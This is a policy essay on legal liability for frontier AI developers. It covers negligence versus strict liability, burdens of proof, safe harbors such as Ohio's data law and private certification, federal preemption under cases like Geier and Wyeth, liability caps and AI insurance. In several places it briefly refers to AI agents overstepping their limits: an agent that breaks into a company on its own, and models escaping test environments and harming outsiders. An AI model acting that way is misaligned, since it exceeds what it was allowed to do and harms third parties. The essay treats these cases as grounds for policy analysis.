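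Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, whereas "had reason to know" is closer to ordinary carelessness. The difference could decide cases like those of 2026. OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June and let the testing continue, so a plaintiff could at least argue recklessness. Anthropic wrongly believed that its contractor's test environment was closed, which looks careless but probably not reckless.

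The bill would attach criminal penalties to the same failure. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports that panelists at an October event warned against inferring a developer's criminal intent from its agent's unlawful act. A drafter could reserve prison for recklessness and use the lower standard for compensation.

### Strict liability and its critics

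The Future of Life Institute's main argument for strict liability is that victims can't see what happens inside a developer's laboratory. Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove carelessness, and so would not need the developer's records to do it.

Another argument is that a developer should pay for the harm its business causes. The economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) explains why this can affect behavior. Under negligence, a company that meets the standard of care pays nothing, so it has no financial reason to consider running dangerous tests less often. Under strict liability, it also pays for accidents that happen despite that care, so it may decide that some tests aren't worth running.

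Critics reply that strict liability would slow useful work. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy, and RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argued that heavy liability would hurt the United States in its competition with China. A high harm threshold partly answers this objection, since a developer whose models never contribute to a catastrophe would pay no damages under the institute's bill. But the developer would still have to plan for the possibility of a catastrophe, which would be harder for a startup than for Google.

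RedState also objects that the criminal, not the toolmaker, should pay, and compares the idea to charging a carmaker for a bank robbery because the robbers drove away in its car. The comparison is fair when a customer misuses a model in a way that its developer could not reasonably prevent. It doesn't fit an agent that breaks into a company by itself, because no human criminal is using the tool. When the criminals are abroad, as in RedState's example of hackers in China, a rule that only they must pay usually leaves the victim without compensation.

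Open-weight models are the hardest case for strict liability. The institute's bill would make a developer that publishes weights strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of the model. Developers can't control published copies, so many would probably stop publishing their most capable models. Supporters can reply that developers should have to weigh this liability before publishing because they can't intervene afterward. A narrower rule would cover only harm that the release made materially easier to cause. SB 1047 similarly excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

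### Who must prove what

A legislature can keep the fault requirement and still help victims by making the developer prove that it was careful:

> If the plaintiff shows that harm resulted from stolen weights or an escaped agent, the court shall presume that the developer's safeguards were inadequate. The developer may rebut the presumption by proving that it took reasonable care.

This puts the burden on the party with the logs. The product liability model bill uses the same idea in two narrower provisions. A developer that blames someone else's alteration of the model must prove the alteration and its role in the harm. Developers must also keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If a developer can't produce them, the court may assume they would have hurt its case.

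Under the AI LEAD Act's stronger rule, a product that violates an applicable product safety statute "shall be deemed defective" with respect to the risks the statute addresses. It's unclear whether this would help someone who proves that a developer ignored its security plan, because the state laws on plans regulate the company's conduct, while the bill's rule depends on whether the product complied. A drafter who wants a developer's violation of its plan to make the product defective should name those state laws in the rule.

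Causation needs its own rule. The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a defect from an incident that "ordinarily occurs" because of one. That inference works for exploding bottles, but courts have little experience of what ordinarily causes an AI agent to escape. To address missing evidence, a statute could presume causation whenever the developer failed to keep the logs it promised in its security plan.

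A statute could also award damages in proportion to the probability that the missing control would have stopped the theft. Under the usual standard, a patient who shows a 50 percent chance gets nothing. Massachusetts' highest court allowed compensation for a lost chance of survival in a medical malpractice case, *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). Under a similar rule for model theft, the same patient would get $1 million for $2 million in losses. The drawback is that a developer would sometimes pay for thefts that the missing control would not have prevented.

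### Comparing the rules

Suppose, for illustration, that a failure of safeguards causes $1 billion in harm and the victims have a 50 percent chance of proving causation. Their chance of winning on breach of duty is 30 percent if they must prove it and 70 percent with a presumption. The last column assumes that a rule about missing logs raises the chance of proving causation to 80 percent.

| Rule | Chance of establishing breach | Expected liability | With the rule about logs |
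|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 30% | $150 million | $240 million |
| Negligence with a presumption | 70% | $350 million | $560 million |
| Strict liability | No breach needed | $500 million | $800 million |

Strict liability alone still leaves half the harm with the victims. The presumption and the log rule together produce more expected liability than strict liability alone, so they are a good alternative for a legislature that can't agree on strict liability.

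A developer's incentive to take care depends on how much that care reduces its expected liability, not on the total it expects to pay. Suppose the yearly chance of this failure is 2 percent, and a control costing $4 million a year would halve it. The control is worth buying because it prevents $10 million in expected harm a year. With a 50 percent chance of proving causation, a careless developer expects to pay $3 million a year under negligence. If it buys the control and courts recognize its care, it pays nothing, but the $3 million saved is less than the control costs. With a presumption, the saving rises to $7 million. Under strict liability, the control saves $5 million by cutting the expected bill from $10 million to $5 million.

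The presumption therefore gives the developer the strongest reason to buy this control, as long as a careful developer can rebut it. If careful developers still lost half as often as careless ones, the saving would fall to about $5.3 million, close to the result under strict liability.

### Which losses count

The AI LEAD Act's definition of harm covers psychological anguish and emotional distress, as Reason notes. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 has a similar list that also includes financial and reputational injury, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A list that broad makes sense for chatbots that harm their users, but after a cyberattack it could let thousands of businesses sue over lost sales.

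A statute could cover the hospital's lost income and the cost of restoring its systems, because the attackers hit the hospital directly, and exclude businesses that lost only passing trade, such as the café in the hospital example. That line is somewhat arbitrary, since an outage at a payment network could ruin shops that nobody attacked. A drafter could make an exception that lets customers of an essential service recover losses above a minimum amount.

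### Dividing responsibility

The developer of a model, a firm that builds a product on it, a cloud provider and the business that uses the product may all share responsibility for a harm. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, and the one that paid can then ask the others for their shares. If a developer is 70 percent responsible for $10 million in harm and a bankrupt vendor is responsible for the rest, the developer pays all $10 million. If liability is only several, the developer pays $7 million and the victim goes uncompensated for the other $3 million.

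The AI LEAD Act confuses joint and several liability with several liability. Under the Act, a developer and a deployer may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which sounds like several liability. The product liability model bill makes each company liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause, which could be read the same way.

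Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, though it can then seek repayment from the developer. A small clinic that uses a free model from a foreign laboratory could therefore have to take on that laboratory's liability. This ensures that the victim has someone to sue, but the clinic can do little to make the model safer and is unlikely to recover much from a company that the court couldn't reach.

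The model bills differ on cloud providers. The product liability bill counts hosting a model for third parties as distribution, so a cloud provider could share liability if its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The strict liability bill exempts infrastructure providers. SB 1047 would have given computing providers a narrower duty to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A sensible division would hold the cloud provider responsible for the locks, guards and networks it controls, and the developer responsible for the rest of the weights' security.

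The law should state clearly what mental state makes the operator of an AI agent liable. MeriTalk says the Hawley-Murphy bill would reach operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage. Courts ask whether a person was reckless, and an agent isn't a person. If the bill uses the same wording, an operator could be liable merely for knowingly running an agent, or could escape liability because software has no state of mind. The drafter should make liability depend on whether the operator ignored a serious risk that the agent would break into a computer system.

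Human oversight also has practical limits. One factor in the product liability bill is whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time under working conditions. Krishnan reports that METR president Chris Painter told senators in September that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise in detail. A law that defined adequate care as human approval of every action would therefore achieve little.

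### Whether contracts may move the bill

Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term doesn't normally remove the rights of a stranger like the patient, who never agreed to it. But it can make a small customer repay the developer after the patient wins, which gives the developer less reason to take care.

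All the main texts restrict contract terms that limit or shift liability. SB 1047 would have voided contracts that shifted liability to customers in exchange for access. The AI LEAD Act bars terms that "unreasonably" limit liability, so parties could dispute which limits are allowed. The institute's product liability bill goes further by voiding any promise by a company in the supply chain to cover a frontier developer's liability under the act, even if the customer is a bank that negotiated the contract with its own lawyers.

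That ban may be too broad. A bank that ignores the developer's advice and turns off a safeguard should be able to promise to pay for any resulting harm. A drafter could allow such promises for risks the customer creates and controls, while banning them for weight security, training and testing, which customers can't inspect. State bans also have limited reach. The institute's bill makes the terms unenforceable in the enacting state's courts, so a developer may try to enforce them elsewhere.

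### Punitive damages for harm too large to compensate

A developer can't pay more than it owns. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophe earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that revealed that risk. He would let courts award these damages without finding the malice or recklessness they normally require.

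Suppose a type of agent test has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 million in ordinary damage and a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 million per test. Since ordinary accidents happen once in 100 tests, a court would add $100 million to each $10 million award to make the developer bear that cost. The developer would then want to avoid the test even if it expected to be bankrupt before anyone could collect for the catastrophe.

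The arithmetic is sound, but it relies on guesses. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the punitive award would be $1 billion, and juries have no reliable way to choose between the two numbers. Courts may also resist awards this large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive awards to punish harm to people outside the case, and Weil's proposal is largely about harm that would fall on such people.

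A legislature could keep the idea but have an agency, rather than juries, estimate the risk. The agency could publish estimates for particular kinds of failure, and a developer could pay the state a corresponding charge after each failure. The estimates would still be uncertain, but experts could revise them openly and companies would know the charges in advance. SB 1047 took a more conventional approach and would have let the attorney general seek punitive damages under California's existing standard, which requires malice, oppression or fraud.

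### Does liability make people more careful?

No AI liability statute has existed long enough to measure its effect, so the evidence comes from other fields and is mixed. Some of the better evidence that liability works comes from hospitals. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries to patients rose in states after they capped malpractice damages.

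Other medical studies suggest that liability can lead to precautions of little value. Kessler and McClellan's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996) found that, for elderly patients with serious heart disease, reforms that directly limited doctors' liability cut hospital spending by 5 to 9 percent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. A developer afraid of being sued might likewise pay for more paperwork and legal review without making its model weights any harder to steal.

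Evidence on whether liability makes drivers safer is mixed. Some American states replaced part of drivers' liability with no-fault insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that this led to more traffic deaths, while Loughran (2001), in a RAND study, found no significant effect on accidents. Drivers also risk their own lives, so liability may matter less to them than to a developer's executives, who mostly don't face physical danger from stolen weights.

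The effect of liability on innovation also depends on how heavy the liability is. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that manufacturers with moderate product liability costs tended to spend more on research, while those with very high costs tended to spend less. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply when suppliers of the plastics used in them suddenly faced much greater liability risk. That is a good reason to be careful about making cloud providers and other suppliers liable for everything a frontier model does.

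Companies may also respond by moving risky work into separate firms instead of making it safer. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found that liability for long-term hazards encouraged small firms to take over risky work in hazardous industries, since a firm with few assets has little to lose. A frontier developer could similarly run its riskiest agent tests in a thinly funded subsidiary. SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard corporate structures that companies had set up to limit their liability unreasonably, and a new statute should copy that provision.

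## Limiting liability through safe harbors, preemption, caps and insurance

When a legislature creates new liability, developers usually ask it to limit that liability too. A limit can reward a company for meeting a security standard, make clear in advance what a court will accept, or keep the possible loss small enough for an insurer to cover. But victims may lose the whole claim, the right to argue that the standard was too weak, or compensation for losses above a cap.

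### Four strengths of safe harbor

Safe harbors differ mainly in how much they leave a court to decide. Suppose again that criminals use a stolen model to attack a hospital, and a patient suffers $2 million in losses. The developer held a valid security certificate, but its staff had ignored an alert for a week before the theft.

| Form | What it does | The patient's position |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Ends the claim if the developer holds the certificate | Gets nothing, unless an exception applies |
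| Affirmative defense | Ends the claim if the developer proves that it had and followed a qualifying program | Can win only if the developer fails to prove this, for instance because ignoring the alert broke the program |
| Presumption of care | Makes the court assume the developer was careful until the patient proves otherwise | Can win by proving that ignoring the alert was careless |
| Bar on punitive damages | Removes only the sum meant to punish | Can still recover the full $2 million by proving negligence |

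A presumption of care protects the developer less than it seems to, because a plaintiff suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The presumption would matter more if the statute also required stronger proof than usual, or if the presumption replaced a rule that made the developer prove its own care.

### Ohio and Connecticut

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives businesses an affirmative defense to tort claims over data breaches. To qualify, a business must have and follow a written cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. How extensive the program must be depends on the business's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools. When a framework changes, the business has a year to update its program.

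The defense still leaves companies with some uncertainty, because a defendant has to prove that its program reasonably conformed to a listed framework, and experts can dispute that as much as they can dispute reasonable care. The act also covers only personal information, so it would not help a developer that lost model weights. If a legislature extended the act to weights without changing the list of frameworks, a developer could choose weak values for the settings those frameworks leave open and still escape liability.

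Connecticut's 2021 law uses a similar list but removes only punitive damages, so victims can still claim compensation. When a framework is revised, a company has six months to adopt the new version. The protection doesn't apply if the company's failure amounted to gross negligence or to willful or wanton conduct. Connecticut courts generally award punitive damages only for reckless or worse behavior, so this exception excludes most of the cases in which the protection would matter. They also usually limit common-law punitive damages to the plaintiff's legal costs. As a result, the law barely reduces what victims can recover and gives companies little reason to spend money on security.

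Utah, which adopted an affirmative defense in 2021, has an exception that suits the failures of 2026 better. A company loses the defense if it actually knew of a threat, did not act within a reasonable time, and the threat then caused the breach. A drafter could adapt this for frontier developers:

> A developer may not rely on this section if it received a credible alert that a safeguard was failing and did not act on the alert within 24 hours, and the failure contributed to the harm.

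### What the evidence shows

No published study appears to show that the Ohio or Connecticut law improved security. Measuring an effect would be hard, because companies rarely disclose their controls and a company with better monitoring may report more breaches. Few reported court decisions seem to have depended on either law, so companies have had little chance to learn how much protection the laws provide.

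Medical malpractice is a rough comparison. Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and estimated that a safe harbor for doctors who followed approved guidelines would have changed the result in the doctor's favor in only about 1 percent of them. A safe harbor that so rarely changes the result is unlikely to change behavior much, unless people overestimate how much it protects them. Disclosure laws have better support. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) found that state laws requiring notice of data breaches reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent.

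A legislature that wants to try a safe harbor could also collect evidence on whether it works. The law could require every developer that claims protection to file its attack-test results with the regulator each year, and could expire after five years unless those results improve.

### Private certification in exchange for immunity

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a much larger trade. A government body would license private certifiers, and developers could voluntarily seek certification that they met a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect them from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which is part of the movement for private verification that would benefit from the proposal.

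He compares developers to utilities. A person defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, and the power company doesn't pay when a customer misuses electricity. The comparison works when a customer uses a chatbot to polish a scam letter. It is weaker when the customer gets expert help with a cyberattack, because the developer supplied the expertise as well as the connection, and can screen requests in a way that a phone company cannot.

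According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, an essay on the proposal, a developer would lose the protection for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behavior. Ball would also keep developers liable when their own model escapes a test environment and harms outsiders, so this safe harbor would not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face. A legislature could limit the protection to harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that threshold, the developer might get only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection at all.

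Ball's wording leaves it unclear whether developers are protected from liability when a model is stolen. His paper describes protection from liability for "customer misuse", and a thief is not a customer. But the outline in *Liability for Misuse of Models* refers to misuse "by others", which could include a thief. The hospital patient can still sue the developer if theft is not covered, but if it is, the patient can sue only the criminals, who may be impossible to find, unless the developer's security was grossly negligent. A drafter who adopts the scheme should explicitly exclude theft from the protection, because the developer controls its own security regardless of what its customers do.

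Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a June 2025 bill, proposes a narrower trade of the same kind. It would protect a developer from civil suits over mistakes its model makes while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish and update technical information about the model and its known limits. The developer would lose the protection for recklessness, fraud or willful misconduct.

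Under the RISE Act, a patient harmed because a doctor relied on a model could sue the doctor but not the developer. If the doctor had been careful and the model's flaw was undetectable, the patient would get nothing. The bill encourages transparency rather than security, because a developer could publish excellent documentation and still guard its weights badly. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January unless both chambers pass it first.

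California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, came closer to Ball's design. Early versions offered privately certified developers protection in suits over personal injury and property damage. Those versions show how a state might offer liability protection in exchange for certification, but they don't establish that California law does so. Before relying on that protection, a developer's lawyer would have to find it in the chaptered text, which the state files after the governor signs the bill.

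### The race to the bottom

A certifier that competes for clients has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who wants next year's contract. Granting immunity to certified developers makes this worse, because the certificate protects them from paying damages even if nobody trusts it.

Research on other inspections supports the concern. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied vehicle emissions tests in New York and found that garages facing more local competition passed more cars. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment on factory pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Some factories hired and paid their own auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some readings. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't,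 and their factories then polluted less.

Ball would instead have the government body audit and relicense certifiers regularly, with the power to revoke the license of one that was negligent. Revocation would end liability protection for every developer the certifier served, so a careful developer would have reason to avoid a lenient certifier. He argues that a single regulator would be worse, because it would be slower and would give every interest group one target to lobby.

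Revoking a certifier's license is a strong threat in principle but may be hard to carry out. If two certifiers served five developers, revoking one license could expose three of the country's largest technology companies to lawsuits in a single day, and officials would face great pressure to accept a promise of reform instead. The scheme also needs a rule on whether developers keep their immunity for harm that happened before the revocation. If they do, they have less reason to care whether their certifier is good.

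*Liability for Misuse of Models* suggests making certifiers post a bond that they would lose after a failure and that could help pay victims. The essay would also require developers to carry insurance and set the damage threshold far below $500 million, at roughly $50 million to $70 million, which is two or three times the median "nuclear" verdict of $23.8 million. Both changes would make careless certification more expensive. The Gujarat experiment supports having the regulator assign certifiers, as it could with auditors, but assigning them would remove the competition that Ball considers the main attraction.

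The FRONTIER Act would protect the licensed verifiers (IVOs) that assess models, rather than the developers. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted a liability shield for IVOs in the June discussion draft, and the July text from the US House of Representatives gives the details. No one could sue an IVO for losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, except over death or serious injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents before the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

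This shield applies where the harm is greatest. A hospital that lost $50 million worth of equipment in a catastrophe could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied, because the exception covers only deaths and injuries. Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the FRONTIER Act takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, a law on vaccines and other emergency medical products, and omits the compensation fund that the PREP Act pairs with immunity.

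### Whether a federal standard would end state suits

A federal law can block a state tort claim even if its text doesn't mention tort claims. Courts first look at what Congress wrote about state law, then ask whether the state claim would conflict with the federal scheme.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, assessment by outsiders, and incident reporting. It would leave in place generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, most rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules on what state governments buy, and it does not mention tort law.

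| State law | Likely result under the July text |
|---|---|
| A duty to publish a security plan, hire an auditor or report incidents | Displaced |
| A minimum level of protection for model weights | Uncertain, because it isn't literally disclosure, assessment or reporting |
| An ordinary negligence claim over weak security | Saved as generally applicable law, unless it conflicts with a federal rule |
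| A claim that the developer should have warned people about its model | Probably saved, though it comes closest to the ban on new disclosure duties |
| A new liability statute aimed at AI developers | Not saved as general law, but perhaps outside the three areas |

The word "requirement" in the section could cause trouble for the fourth row. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court read the same word in a medical device law to include duties that juries enforce through tort suits. A developer could argue that a verdict for failing to warn is a new requirement about disclosure. The patient would answer that negligence law is old and applies to everyone.

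The word "new" is also unclear. The sponsors' summary from the US House of Representatives names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but California could argue that its 2025 law is not new. Section 9 would apply on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their first federal plans. A person injured in the meantime could find it harder to use a developer's breach of its state plan as proof of negligence, and would have no federal plan to cite instead.

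### *Geier* and *Wyeth*

Even if a federal statute preserves general law, a claim under that law can still be preempted if it conflicts with a federal rule. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a 1987 Accord claimed that the car should have had a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints so that the industry could phase them in and learn which worked best. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that a state duty to install airbags would defeat that plan. The federal law had a clause preserving common-law liability, but the Court held that such a clause doesn't prevent ordinary conflict preemption.

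By contrast, the Court found no preemption in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, and a Vermont jury found the warning label inadequate. Wyeth argued that the Food and Drug Administration's approval of the label preempted her suit. The Court upheld the verdict because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval, and nothing showed that the agency would have refused the change. It treated the federal label requirements as a minimum and gave no weight to the agency's announcement that such suits were preempted.

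A security rule could fall under either case. Suppose a federal regulation requires developers to limit outbound data to 100 gigabytes a day, and a jury decides that a careful developer would have chosen 1 gigabyte. The developer could have obeyed both, so under *Wyeth* the claim would probably survive. Now suppose the agency let developers choose between hardware limiters and software monitoring, explaining that it wanted to compare them before requiring either. A claim that hardware was the only careful choice would look more like the one preempted in *Geier*. But offering a choice isn't enough by itself to preempt a claim. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a suit over a type of seat belt that federal rules had made optional, because preserving the choice was not an important federal aim.

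Congress can avoid years of litigation with a clause that mentions conflict directly:

> Nothing in this Act, and no rule or order under it, displaces a claim for damages under state law unless the developer could not comply with both federal and state law. Compliance with this Act is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it.

The clause would preserve the patient's claim while letting the developer show the jury that it met the federal standard. Developers would object that juries in 50 states could then demand different controls, a risk that tort law already imposes on most national manufacturers.

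### The bill in December 2026

Rep. Trahan's office says that the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause between June and July, and that this won the support of the advocacy group Public Knowledge. ARI, another advocacy group, still objected that the clause would preempt state laws immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to build, and that the clause would never expire.

Trahan has since proposed turning the clause into "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She released a summary on November 19 but had not released the full text by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that someone would have to decide which state laws are "more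 protective". That could be difficult if, say, a state required faster incident reports but weaker audits.

The industry wants something closer to one national rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, asked for a harmonized standard at a December panel. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center preferred a strong federal law that leaves direct conflicts to the ordinary preemption rules. Under Butler's approach, courts would apply *Geier* and *Wyeth* to decide whether federal law preempts tort claims.

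Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would displace more state law. Her office says it would preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, a category that would more clearly include a minimum standard for weight security. But the draft's general savings clause may leave substantial room for state law, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

### When the developer can't pay

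A developer worth $20 billion that causes $200 billion in harm can pay for at most a tenth of it, whatever the liability standard. Victims, their insurers or taxpayers bear the rest. The developer also has less reason to take care, because it can't lose more than it is worth.

Suppose the yearly chance of such a disaster is 1 percent, and a control costing $500 million a year would halve it. The control prevents $1 billion in expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But the developer can lose only its own $20 billion, so the control saves the company just $100 million a year. The table's figures are for a case in which victims always win and the insurer's price falls in proportion to the risk.

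| Rule | Most that the developer and its insurer would pay | Yearly saving from the control |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance or cap | $20 billion | $100 million |
| $10 billion of mandatory insurance | $30 billion | $150 million |
| $5 billion liability cap | $5 billion | $25 million |

Under every rule, the developer would do better financially by leaving the control out. Only a regulator that requires the control, or a penalty that applies before the disaster, would change that.

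Mandatory insurance still helps with more ordinary accidents. It gives victims a solvent party to collect from, and an insurer may insist on tests that the developer would rather skip. But if the premium is the same for strong and weak security, a developer fully insured against a $10 million accident no longer saves money by preventing one. A statute should therefore require insurers to see the results of outside attack tests before setting premiums.

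Liability caps are harder to justify because they can reduce what victims recover. If a company worth $20 billion caused $200 billion of harm, victims might recover 10 cents on the dollar without a cap, but only 2.5 cents with a $5 billion cap. Caps do make losses predictable and insurable, and may persuade investors to fund a useful but risky industry, but victims should at least get something in return, such as payment without having to prove fault.

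### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes roughly that exchange for American nuclear power. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a 5 percent surcharge if necessary. With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide around $16 billion. If an accident is serious enough, operators give up their main defenses, so victims don't need to prove carelessness.

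Liability stops at that total. Congress has promised to consider further help if the damage is greater, but has not committed to any amount. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld an earlier and much lower cap, and in 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065. The largest American claim so far, from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, cost insurers about $71 million. A disaster could cost many times more than the fund could cover. Japan's government, for example, has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

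The shared second layer is the part most worth copying, because each nuclear operator helps pay for the others' accidents and so has a reason to care about their safety. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance. Frontier developers who expected to share the cost of a careless rival's accidents could similarly press it to secure its model weights.

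AI developers would find a shared pool much harder to fund. A $15 billion second layer would cost five developers $3 billion each. To cover $200 billion, they would owe $40 billion each, twice the value of the company in the example. Nuclear operators pay in yearly installments of about $25 million per reactor, so a full contribution takes more than six years. Victims of an AI disaster might have to wait just as long. A pool run by the largest companies could also charge new competitors so much that they stayed out.

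Price-Anderson also depends on government inspection. Nuclear operators need a federal license and must follow detailed safety rules, which partly replace the financial pressure that a liability cap removes. No American law yet requires frontier developers to meet a minimum level of security. Without such a requirement, a cap would weaken the financial pressure on developers without replacing it.

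### What insurers cover now

The private insurance market for AI is small and confusing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the exposure is "silent coverage", meaning general, professional or cyber policies that neither mention AI agents nor charge for covering them. A company may be covered unintentionally and learn only after a loss whether its insurer agrees that it is.

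Insurers have begun to exclude some AI and cyber risks. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. This requirement could rule out cover for some of the worst uses of a model stolen by a foreign government.

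Some insurers sell policies written for AI, but the cover they offer is modest. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.15 percent of a $200 billion disaster.

Trout and colleagues believe that coverage in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data and develop common standards. Their corresponding author works at a company that sells AI insurance, which is a reason for some caution about their optimism. The obstacles they list are convincing. Agents change too fast for past losses to predict future ones, and three providers supply over 80 percent of deployments, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses from a failure at an upstream model provider.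 A hospital that uses a commercial model could therefore have a policy that doesn't cover losses from a failure at the model's provider.

Proposals for covering the largest harms include an insurer owned jointly by frontier developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs) and government backstops. A backstop would let private insurers offer more cover by making taxpayers responsible for losses above a set amount. In return, the government should charge each developer a yearly fee that rises with its failures in outside attack tests. This would give developers a reason to improve their security before anyone was hurt, and the unspent fees would be available to compensate victims if they didn't.
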